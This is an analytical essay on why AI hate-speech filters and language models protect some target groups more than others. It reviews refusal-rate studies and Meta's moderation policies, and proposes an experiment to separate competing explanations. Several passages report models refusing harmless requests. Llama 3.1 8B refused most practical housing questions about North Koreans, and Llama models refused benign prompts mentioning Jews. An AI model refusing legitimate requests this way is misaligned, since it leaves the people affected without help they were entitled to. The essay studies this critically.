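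Kumar and colleagues also found that models stereotype more on subjects with fewer published benchmarks. Caste had one benchmark and an average score of 0.73, while race had seven and scored 0.61. Across the nine kinds of bias, the correlation is only about −0.54, which could easily be chance with so few cases. The pattern would fit the idea that developers concentrate on the groups they expect to be tested on, but the researchers say they can't show that benchmarks caused the difference.

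Flattering descriptions such as "respected" and "refined" resemble the favourable half of an envious stereotype. The study shows that models let such compliments to privileged groups through more easily than insults to others, but it doesn't test hostile claims about power. A model that readily writes "Brahmin" in a sentence about purity might still refuse to name a group in a sentence about secretly running the banks. Adding words like "scheming" and "domineering" to the task would test this. The published refusal rates combine all the groups within each kind of bias, so they don't reveal how models treat Jews in particular.

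### Unsafe answers about thirteen groups

Al Hasan and Biswas tested language models directly on hostile content, using ToxiGen's sentences about 13 groups. Another language model classified each answer as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe one.

Their composition adjustment, which gives every group the same mix of harmless and toxic prompts, works like this:

adjusted refusal rate = (rate on harmless prompts × overall share of harmless prompts) + (rate on toxic prompts × overall share of toxic prompts)

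Suppose a model refuses 10% of harmless prompts and 60% of toxic ones, whichever group they mention. If 70% of the prompts about group A are toxic, the model refuses 45% of all prompts about that group (0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 60%). If 40% of the prompts about group B are toxic, it refuses 30% (0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 60%). The model seems to protect group A more, although it treats both groups identically. The adjusted rate corrects for this by applying the whole benchmark's share of toxic prompts to each group. If that share is 50%, the adjusted rate is 35% for both groups (0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 60%).

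In practice the adjustment changed little on ToxiGen. For the model Llama-3.1-8B, it moved the refusal rate by about half a percentage point for prompts about Jews and by less than a tenth of a point for prompts about Muslims. The share of toxic prompts that got an unsafe answer doesn't need this adjustment, because it leaves out harmless prompts altogether. These are the shares for three of the models:

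| Target of the prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-7B | Airavata-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.20% | 0.13% | 4.58% |
| Jewish people | 0.19% | 0.59% | 3.69% |
| Chinese people | 0.17% | 0.26% | 2.96% |
| Black people | 0.15% | 0.30% | 3.00% |
| Asian people | 0.12% | 0.36% | 2.58% |
| People with mental disabilities | 0.06% | 0.05% | 8.99% |
| Muslims | 0.04% | 0.15% | 3.95% |

DeepSeek-R1-7B fits the hypothesis best. Of all 13 groups, it gave the most unsafe answers about Jewish people and the next most about Asian people, and Americans stereotype both groups as competent but cold. Airavata-7B contradicts the hypothesis. It gave the fewest unsafe answers about Asian people and by far the most about people with mental disabilities (8.99%, the highest figure for any group and model in the study), and Americans do not generally see disabled people as powerful.

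The differences for Llama-3.1-8B are tiny. If about half of each group's prompts were toxic, as in ToxiGen overall, the model gave about 19 unsafe answers about Jews and four about Muslims, out of nearly 10,000 toxic prompts for each group.

The choice of judge matters more than these gaps. The main judge, a version of Llama, labeled 0.11% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to toxic prompts unsafe, while a second judge, a version of Qwen, labeled 1.12% unsafe. To check which judge was more reliable, Al Hasan and Biswas had one author examine 50 cases where the judges disagreed. They report that the author agreed with the Llama judge in 47 cases and with the Qwen judge in 41, which is impossible if the judges disagreed in all 50.

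The models together show at most a weak pattern in the direction of the hypothesis. The paper's table lists 22 models, one more than its stated total. Thirteen gave unsafe answers more often about Jews than about Muslims, seven did the opposite, and two did so equally often for both. Several of the models belong to the same family, so their results are not independent.

The table also gives little support to the paper's conclusion that models protect disabled people less than racial and religious groups. Only four models gave unsafe answers more often about people with mental disabilities than about Jews, while 12 gave them more often about Jews. The conclusion seems to rest largely on the results for Airavata-7B.

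Llama-3.1-8B was much more likely to refuse harmless prompts about Jews than to answer toxic ones unsafely. It refused 16.32% of these harmless prompts, compared with 8.61% across all groups. A related model, Llama-3-8B, refused to respond to someone who had written about being proud to be Jewish. Like Perspective, these models seem to react to the word "Jewish" itself.

### Which groups models refuse to insult

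In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) turned 800 harmful requests from an existing dataset into templates and filled in each of 41 groups as the target. They sent the requests to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B, all of which now have successors.

Among religious groups, all three models refused most often when asked to attack Jews or Muslims, and least often when asked to attack Taoists. Refusal rates were also low for Christians and atheists. They were consistently low for Americans, Canadians and French people, and high for Mexicans. GPT-4o refused at about the same rate for men, women and transgender people, but Gemini and Llama refused more often for transgender people than for men and women.

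Exposure to many examples of hate against a group explains the models' refusals better than the group's power does. The low refusal rates for Americans, Christians and men could support the claim that models neglect high-status groups, but the rates were also low for women, and they were among the highest for the group most envied in American surveys. The models would also attack Taoists, whom few people consider powerful.

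Llama wrote a fictional news report blaming Taoists for global conflicts but refused to write the same report about Jews. This accusation is close to the kind found in envious stereotypes. The refusal is only one example, but it is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts for Jews.

Khorramrouz and Levy partly relied on each model to sort its own answers into refusals, partial refusals (which follow the request but add a warning) and full compliance. Human annotators agreed closely with the models about which answers were refusals, but the models often confused compliance with partial refusal. This makes the comparison between groups more reliable for outright refusals than for the other two categories.

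Kim and colleagues also asked for jokes, but named both the person telling the joke and the person it was about. They used 80 requests and 33 identities, and compared each pair in both directions. For a wealthy and a poor person, the gap is:

refusal gap = refusals (wealthy person jokes about poor person) − refusals (poor person jokes about wealthy person)

The researchers highlight the pair with the largest gap in each category. Four of those gaps, in percentage points, are:

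| Joke the model refused more often | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-Reasoner | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthy person about poor person | 67.5 | 58.8 | 61.3 | 27.5 | 3.8 |
| White person about Black person | 16.3 | 43.8 | 43.8 | 33.8 | 25.0 |
| Man about woman | 32.5 | 25.0 | 38.8 | 21.3 | 6.3 |
| Atheist about Jewish person | 31.3 | 15.0 | 25.0 | 8.8 | 3.8 |

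The gaps below 10 points, and GPT-4o's 15.0 for atheists and Jews, could be due to chance. The others are statistically significant.

Reversing a joke changes both the speaker and the target, so the gap could mean that a model distrusts wealthy speakers, protects poor targets or does both. A second set of requests that named only the target helps to separate these. Writing R(poor) for the refusal rate when a request names only a poor target, and "speaker effect" for the change when it also names the speaker, the gap becomes:

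refusal gap = [R(poor) − R(wealthy)] + [speaker effect for wealthy about poor − speaker effect for poor about wealthy]

Neither of those two speaker effects was statistically significant in any of the five models. Most of the large gaps between rich and poor therefore probably come from the target, with the models more willing to mock rich people than poor people. For white and Black people, the speaker mattered as well as the target, at least for GPT-4o, whose refusals of jokes about Black people rose by 10 points when it was told the speaker was white.

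This is good evidence that tuned models are more permissive of attacks on some high-status groups. Whether that is a mistake depends partly on the group. Many people would defend letting models mock the rich as "punching up", and hate-speech rules seldom cover wealth. But rules like Meta's do cover race, and they protect white people as well as Black people.

But the models were less willing to joke about Jews than about the group they were compared with. If models were lenient about groups they associate with competence, we would expect the opposite. The requests were also about things like stupidity, laziness and looks, not secret control. Half of them asked for harmless or light-hearted jokes, so some of the difference comes from models being too cautious about the less privileged group.

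Models can also judge the same conduct differently depending on who does it. When Kim and colleagues gave models jokes that mentioned no identity, the models rated a joke as more malicious when a white person told it to a Black person than when a Black person told it to a white person. *Harsher on Male?* (2026) raises a similar concern that models giving advice may explain identical misconduct differently for a man and a woman. These cases concern how leniently or severely a model treats the person acting, which is separate from whether it protects a group from attack.

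### When a refusal is the harm

More refusals do not always mean better protection. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) asked three small models about living or working with people who had mental health conditions. Llama 3.1 8B refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. On questions about practical decisions such as housing assistance, it refused 58 of 60 about North Koreans and 33 of 60 about Americans. The other two models, Gemma 3 and Mistral, refused none.

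A refusal to discuss housing does not help a North Korean who needs it. Here the model serves the higher-status nationality better, even though its refusals might look like extra care for North Koreans.

Many bias audits would miss this difference because they delete refusals and score only the remaining answers. Including the refusals doesn't solve the problem. One method that Kashif and colleagues tested counts biased words. It found about 2.2 times as much bias in answers about North Koreans as in answers about Americans when refusals were left out. The ratio fell to 1.95 with refusals included, because the model refused more often when asked about North Koreans, and a polite refusal contains hardly any biased words.

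The researchers counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't", but Llama sometimes wrote these with a curved apostrophe, so the search missed 20 refusals of prompts about North Koreans. After correcting for this, they found that Llama refused the practical questions about North Koreans 1.76 times as often as those about Americans. Without the correction, the figure would have been 1.15.

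### What developers report about their own models

Most of the models in these studies are small or have newer successors, so developers' own tests could be a better guide to current systems. Anthropic tested its models for political even-handedness and election integrity. It also used the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which asks about ambiguous situations to see whether a model falls back on stereotypes. The system card's summary says Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but it doesn't compare requests about different target groups.

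OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports safety by category of harm, and its safety overview doesn't compare target groups. In tests that combined text and images, "hate" was a single category, and Astra did slightly worse on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, though the difference was not statistically significant. An overall hate score could stay the same even if a model got better at refusing insults about Muslims and worse at refusing conspiracy theories about Jews.

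## Other explanations, and how to tell them apart

A filter can treat groups unequally even if nobody involved is thinking about warmth or competence. It may follow rules that protect some kinds of group and not others, or norms about whom people feel free to insult. It may miss anything worded indirectly, or its makers may have given it too few examples about certain groups. Any of these could make filters appear to neglect attacks on groups seen as powerful.

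### What hate-speech rules cover

Meta defines hateful conduct as "direct attacks against people" because of a protected characteristic: race, ethnicity, national origin, disability, religion, caste, sexual orientation, sex, gender identity or serious disease. The list omits wealth, class and education, so a post can call either rich or poor people worthless without breaking the rule. The policy gives occupation some protection only in combination with a protected characteristic, so a post can insult bankers unless it also refers to their religion, for example.

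If filters simply follow such lists, they will be equally lenient about attacks on the rich and the poor. Fasching and Lelkes's scores, which were higher for race and religion than for class and education, fit this explanation. But the models that Kim and colleagues tested refused jokes about poor people more often than jokes about rich people, so something else must explain that difference.

Some evidence also suggests that general language models don't depend much on the definition they are given. Fasching and Lelkes tried ten prompts on 1,000 potentially harmful sentences before choosing one for their main test. The prompts differed in length, format and whether they defined hate speech. Each model gave nearly the same answers whichever prompt it received, with a Krippendorff's alpha above 0.9. This suggests that the models had learned what to flag during training. This isn't a strong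 test, though, because the definitions may all have covered similar groups.

The wording of Meta's rules could also lead moderators to overlook some envious stereotypes. Meta defines harmful stereotypes as "dehumanizing comparisons" that people have historically used to attack or exclude a group. Its examples include the claim that Jews control the banks, even though that claim doesn't compare Jews to anything less than human. A moderator who relied on the definition instead of the examples could reasonably allow the same claim about another group. The more severe tier also exempts most content about less than half of a group. Conspiracy theories often concern a small elite, so the moderator has to decide whether the accusation is aimed at everyone who shares the elite's religion or ethnicity.

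### When Facebook ranked its targets

Facebook (now Meta) used to treat attacks on all protected groups alike, but its staff had doubts. At a policy forum, the company discussed whether to treat gender differently from other protected characteristics, citing "boys are gross" as one example (Facebook, 2019).

The *Washington Post* later obtained internal documents about what Facebook's software was catching. According to Dwoskin, Tiku and Timberg, one document from April 2020 said that roughly 90% of the hate speech subject to removal was contempt, inferiority and disgust aimed at white people and men. That is a share of the posts caught, not the share of attacks on white people and men that the software caught, so it is weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that filters are lenient about high-status groups. Mild insults to men were very common on the site, and the software was better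 at finding common insults than rare, vicious ones. Facebook had also decided not to let the software delete many slurs automatically, because it couldn't tell when people were using them in a friendly way.

In 2019 the researchers asked more than 10,000 users to rate 75 examples of hate speech. Of the ten that users thought most harmful, five were about Black people and two were about LGBTQ people. The other three were violent comments about women, Mexicans and white people. None of the ten was about Jews, but the *Post* does not say how many of the 75 were or what they alleged, so this may not show leniency towards attacks on an envied group. The violent comment about white people shows that users could rank a post among the most harmful even when its target had high status.

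The researchers proposed that the software should automatically delete only hate speech against Black, Jewish, Muslim, LGBTQ and multiracial people, and direct threats against anyone. Executives rejected this in February 2020, partly because the software would no longer have deleted attacks on women or Mexicans. But they agreed to stop automatically deleting contemptuous comments about white people, men and Americans. Dwoskin, Tiku and Kelly (2020), in *Facebook will start policing anti-Black hate speech more aggressively than anti-White comments*, reported that this change reduced deletions by about 10,000 a day. The comments still broke the rules, and users could still report them.

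After that change, Facebook's software under-flagged attacks on some high-status groups because executives had decided it should. An outside researcher who measured the gap might have blamed biased annotators. Perceived competence also doesn't explain which groups the company prioritized. Americans rate both Jews and white people as highly competent, but the researchers ranked Jews among the groups most in need of protection and white people among those least in need of it. Their ranking followed perceived harm and a history of persecution.

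In August 2020, Facebook banned claims that Jews run the world or control major institutions. *Facebook bans racist depictions of Jews and Black people* (Saeed, 2020) reports that the company described the ban as a way to cover "certain kinds of implicit hate speech". Before then, moderators could remove such claims only under a more general rule.

### What changed in 2025

Meta revised its rules again on 7 January 2025. GLAAD, an American LGBTQ advocacy group, said the same day that the company had weakened protections for LGBTQ people, people of colour, women and immigrants.

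Meta's marked-up text shows that its list of banned statements no longer includes saying that one hates or doesn't respect a group. Calling a whole group thieves or dirty moved from the more severe tier to the milder one. Users may now call people mentally ill because of their gender or sexual orientation. The claim that Jews control financial, political or media institutions stayed in the more severe tier.

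The revision therefore relaxed the rules on many contemptuous insults but kept the ban on the best-known envious stereotype. If filters follow written rules, Meta's filters should have become more lenient about contempt but should treat the control claim much as before. If annotators' views of competence matter more than the rules, the revision should have had less effect.

Outsiders would need Meta's data to check this, and the data may not exist. Laura Murphy, who led an independent civil rights audit of Facebook, said the company told her it did not record which groups hate speech targeted. But the internal documents suggest it had collected at least some data of that kind.

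### Whom people feel free to dislike

Annotators may also have learned from other people which groups it is acceptable to insult. In *Social Norms and the Expression and Suppression of Prejudice*, Crandall, Eshleman and O'Brien (2002) asked Americans whether it was definitely, maybe or definitely not OK to have negative feelings about each of 105 groups. Participants mostly accepted prejudice against people known for stealing, cheating or lying, and rejected prejudice against racial minorities. They were divided about groups such as college teachers who spoke poor English. Across the groups, the acceptability of a prejudice correlated at 0.96 with how much of it people reported.

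Norms can explain why people treat two groups differently even when they see both as competent. People stereotype both the rich and Jews as competent but cold. Yet *Norms of prejudice* (Alvarez-Benjumea, Winter and Zhang, 2024) reports that people typically feel comfortable saying offensive things about the wealthy and hold back about ethnic minorities. This would account for language models that readily mock the rich but are strict about Jews, if their training reflects the same norms.

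The correlation of 0.96 doesn't show that norms cause people to flag posts, because Crandall and colleagues didn't ask anyone to label posts. It is also so high that the two questions may have measured nearly the same attitude. And the explanations based on norms and status may not conflict. People might find it acceptable to insult the rich because they think rich people are powerful and can take it. Status would then still be the cause, affecting labels through the norm.

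Changes in norms offer a way to separate the two. *Donald Trump’s 2024 election win increased the social acceptability of prejudice* (Dolan, 2026) describes an updated study by Samuel Arnold, Crandall and others. The researchers asked 362 students about 128 groups shortly before the 2024 American presidential election, and another 261 students shortly after. Another 188 students rated how negatively Trump had spoken about each group. Attitudes were mostly stable, but prejudice became somewhat more acceptable against the groups he had spoken about most harshly, including Haitians and Asian Americans. This was true among both Democratic and Republican students.

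People's beliefs about Asian Americans' competence probably changed little in those few weeks. If annotators labelled the same posts before and after an election like this one, and flagged fewer attacks on Asian Americans afterwards, norms would be a better explanation than beliefs about competence. But the effects in the study were small, and other events could have changed the students' answers.

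Norms also differ between annotators. Alvarez-Benjumea and colleagues had about 4,600 Americans rate offensive statements about nine groups. Participants rated some statements by how offensive they personally found them and others by how offensive they thought most people would find them. White Republicans expected 0.36 standard deviations more disapproval of anti-white statements than non-white participants did, while white Democrats did not differ from non-white participants. The majority label for an attack on white people could therefore depend on how many of the annotators were white Republicans.

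These results don't show whether people find attacks on white people milder than attacks on other groups. The researchers standardised the ratings of each statement separately because they didn't think insults to different groups could be matched. For example, no insult to white people is equivalent to the worst slur for Black people.

### Attacks that leave the accusation unsaid

Filters that rely on rude words and group names miss indirect attacks of all kinds, including ones that have nothing to do with power.

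Commercial services missed the most hate in ToxiGen, a dataset of short, mostly machine-written sentences. Those traits could make the sentences harder to classify even if they were explicit. *Watching the Watchers*, the earlier version of Hartmann and colleagues' audit, helps to rule this out because it includes MegaSpeech, another dataset of short, partly machine-written texts, which its makers did not design to be indirect. Texts in both datasets average about 18 words, but all four services in the audit missed more of the hate in ToxiGen, by 8 to 24 percentage points. Indirect wording is the most obvious remaining difference, though the datasets also differ in their topics and in how annotators labelled them.

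If envious stereotypes are more often indirect, a filter will miss them more often without treating them any differently. Suppose that it misses 20% of open attacks and 60% of indirect ones, whatever the stereotype, and that 70% of envious posts are indirect but only 30% of contemptuous ones are:

- Envious posts missed: (0.3 × 20%) + (0.7 × 60%) = 48%
- Contemptuous posts missed: (0.7 × 20%) + (0.3 × 60%) = 32%

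The gap of 16 points disappears when a researcher compares open posts with open posts and indirect posts with indirect posts.

Envious posts are plausibly more indirect, because people can accuse a group of secret control without insulting it, while it is hard to call someone stupid without being rude. Perspective's low scores for posts exploiting the Holocaust also support this explanation, since those posts are seldom about Jewish power. But the 70% and 30% figures are invented, and the real shares could be much closer together.

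How an engineer should fix a filter depends on why it missed a post. If indirect wording is the cause, she should collect more indirect examples about every group, and teaching annotators about envy would do little good. Hartmann and colleagues think a shortage of indirect examples is one likely reason for the services' poor results.

### Groups missing from the data

Developers can only find weaknesses that their tests cover. HateCheck, a set of test sentences published in 2021, is a common way to look for weaknesses in hate-speech classifiers. It covers women, gay people, trans people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants, but not Jews. A filter could get a perfect score on it and still let antisemitic conspiracy theories through.

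Leaving a group out of a filter's training data can make the filter worse at protecting that group, which may be why the services in Hartmann and colleagues' audit treated Asians and Jews so differently. A test that omits the group only hides this weakness.

In the audit, Amazon's service distinguished hateful from harmless texts with an accuracy of about 92% on the Jigsaw dataset and about 70% on ToxiGen. Its Jigsaw score was so high that Hartmann and colleagues think its developers had probably trained it on the same data. High scores on a well-known dataset may therefore be a poor guide to how well a filter handles groups or accusations that the dataset doesn't contain.

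A dataset can also include many hateful sentences about a group but few that make a particular accusation. If most of the hateful sentences about Jews are slurs and threats, a classifier trained on them might not learn to recognize accusations of secret control. Counting how often each group appears in the training data would not reveal this gap.

### Five cases

For each explanation, the table shows which attacks a filter would flag and which it would pass if that explanation alone were true. An open insult here means calling the group stupid or worthless. The first two rows are versions of the warmth-and-competence hypothesis. The norms row assumes that people find it worse to insult the poor than the rich.

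| Explanation | Open insult to the rich | Open insult to the poor | Open insult to Jews | Indirect claim that Jews hold secret power | Indirect attack on poor Black people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leniency about groups seen as competent | Pass | Flag | Pass | Pass | Flag |
| Leniency about accusations of scheming | Flag | Flag | Flag | Pass | Flag |
| Protected characteristics | Pass | Pass | Flag | Flag | Flag |
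| Social norms | Pass | Flag | Flag | Flag if the reader understands it | Flag if the reader understands it |
| Indirect wording | Flag | Flag | Flag | Pass | Pass |
| Coverage | Pass | Pass | Flag | Pass if such claims are rare in the data | Pass if such attacks are rare in the data |

Insults to the rich are a poor test by themselves, because four of the six explanations in the table predict that a filter will pass them. Adding insults to the poor helps, since a filter that only covers protected characteristics should pass both. Open insults to Jews distinguish leniency toward groups seen as competent from the other explanations. A researcher who finds that filters miss claims about secret Jewish power also needs to test indirect attacks on a low-status group (the last column), to see whether filters miss those just as often.

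Protected characteristics and coverage are hard to separate as explanations because dataset makers often choose groups from lists of protected characteristics. The best test cases are protected groups that rarely appear in the data, such as Taoists. The models that Khorramrouz and Levy tested readily produced attacks on Taoists. This favours the coverage explanation, since rules that protect religion apply to Taoists as much as to Muslims.

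### A study to separate the explanations

A researcher could vary all of these things at once. She would choose 24 groups, six for each combination of status and protection:

| | Protected | Not protected |
|---|---|---|
| High status | Jews, Asian Americans and four others | Rich people, Ivy League graduates and four others |
| Low status | Roma, Haitian immigrants and four others | Poor people, school dropouts and four others |

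She would then write 40 hostile sentences with a blank for the group's name. Half would portray the group as incompetent and half as scheming. Within each half, ten would say so openly and ten would only imply it. All 40 would name the group, to separate the effect of indirect wording from the effect of leaving out the name. She would add ten harmless sentences to check for false positives. Filling the blank with each of the 24 groups gives 50 × 24 = 1,200 sentences.

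The study should use accusations that could be made against any group, such as organising to cheat the public or to rig a local vote. Nobody would believe that school dropouts secretly run the world's banks, so annotators might take that sentence as a joke. People who take no further part in the study should first rate how believable and how direct each sentence is, so that the researcher can replace any unsuitable ones.

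Each annotator would label 50 sentences, one from each template, with a randomly chosen group in the blank. Half of the annotators would use rules that protect only the characteristics on Meta's list, and half would use rules that also protect wealth, class and education. With 480 people in each half, every sentence would get 20 labels under each set of rules. Afterwards, the annotators would rate the groups' competence, honesty, friendliness and power. Different people would rate how acceptable it is to dislike each group, because annotators who have just flagged an insult may adjust their answers to match.

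Members of each group would also judge the sentences about their own group. If most of them judged a sentence harmful, it would count as harmful, and a filter that passed it would have made an error. These judgements are needed because the accusation against one group may be worse than the accusation against another. But rich people may be less easily offended than Roma, or less inclined to complain, so members should also judge some sentences about other groups. The researcher could then estimate how strict they are in general.

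One comparison doesn't require anyone to decide which accusation is worse:

extra leniency = (scheming passed − incompetence passed, for high-status groups) − (scheming passed − incompetence passed, for low-status groups)

Suppose a filter passes 50% of the scheming sentences and 20% of the incompetence sentences about high-status groups, a gap of 30 points. If it passes 45% and 15% of the same sentences about low-status groups, the gap is also 30 points, so the extra leniency is 30 − 30 = 0. In that case, the filter misses scheming more often than incompetence, whoever the target is. If the figures for low-status groups are instead 25% and 20%, the extra leniency is 30 − 5 = 25 points, and the filter is especially lenient when the accusation fits the group's reputation.

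The number of groups limits what the study can detect. If pass rates vary between otherwise similar groups with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the standard error for the difference between 12 high-status and 12 low-status groups is 10 × √(1/12 + 1/12) ≈ 4.1 points. The study would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 11 points, and would often miss a smaller one. Adding more sentences per group would hardly help. The extra-leniency figure should be more precise, because each group is compared with itself.

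Two additions to the main design would help with causes it can't isolate. The researcher could invent several ethnic groups and randomly describe each as prosperous or poor, as Fiske and colleagues did with an invented immigrant group. Invented groups have no history or established norms, and they don't appear in training data. She could also train some copies of a classifier on the same number of examples for every group and accusation, train others on the usual uneven data, and compare the two sets.

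Annotators and filters need separate analyses. If annotators flag the scheming sentences and a classifier trained on their labels passes them, lenient labels are not the cause. With both sets of results, these findings would count against each explanation:

- Leniency about groups seen as competent would be in trouble if attacks on high-status and low-status groups passed equally often when they had the same protection, accusation and wording. It would be in more trouble if describing an invented group as prosperous made no difference.
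- If openly worded accusations of scheming were flagged as often as openly worded insults that members found equally harmful, leniency about scheming would be wrong. An extra leniency of zero would count only against the narrower idea that accusations slip through when they fit a group's reputation.
- Protected characteristics would be a poor explanation if filters treated the rich and the poor very differently, or if annotators ignored the rules that added wealth, class and education.
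- The explanation based on norms would fail if the acceptability ratings predicted annotators' labels no better than competence ratings did.
- Indirect wording could not be the whole cause if scheming sentences still passed more often than equally harmful insults when both were open.
- Coverage would be ruled out as the main cause if a classifier trained on equal numbers of examples had the same gaps as one trained on the usual data.
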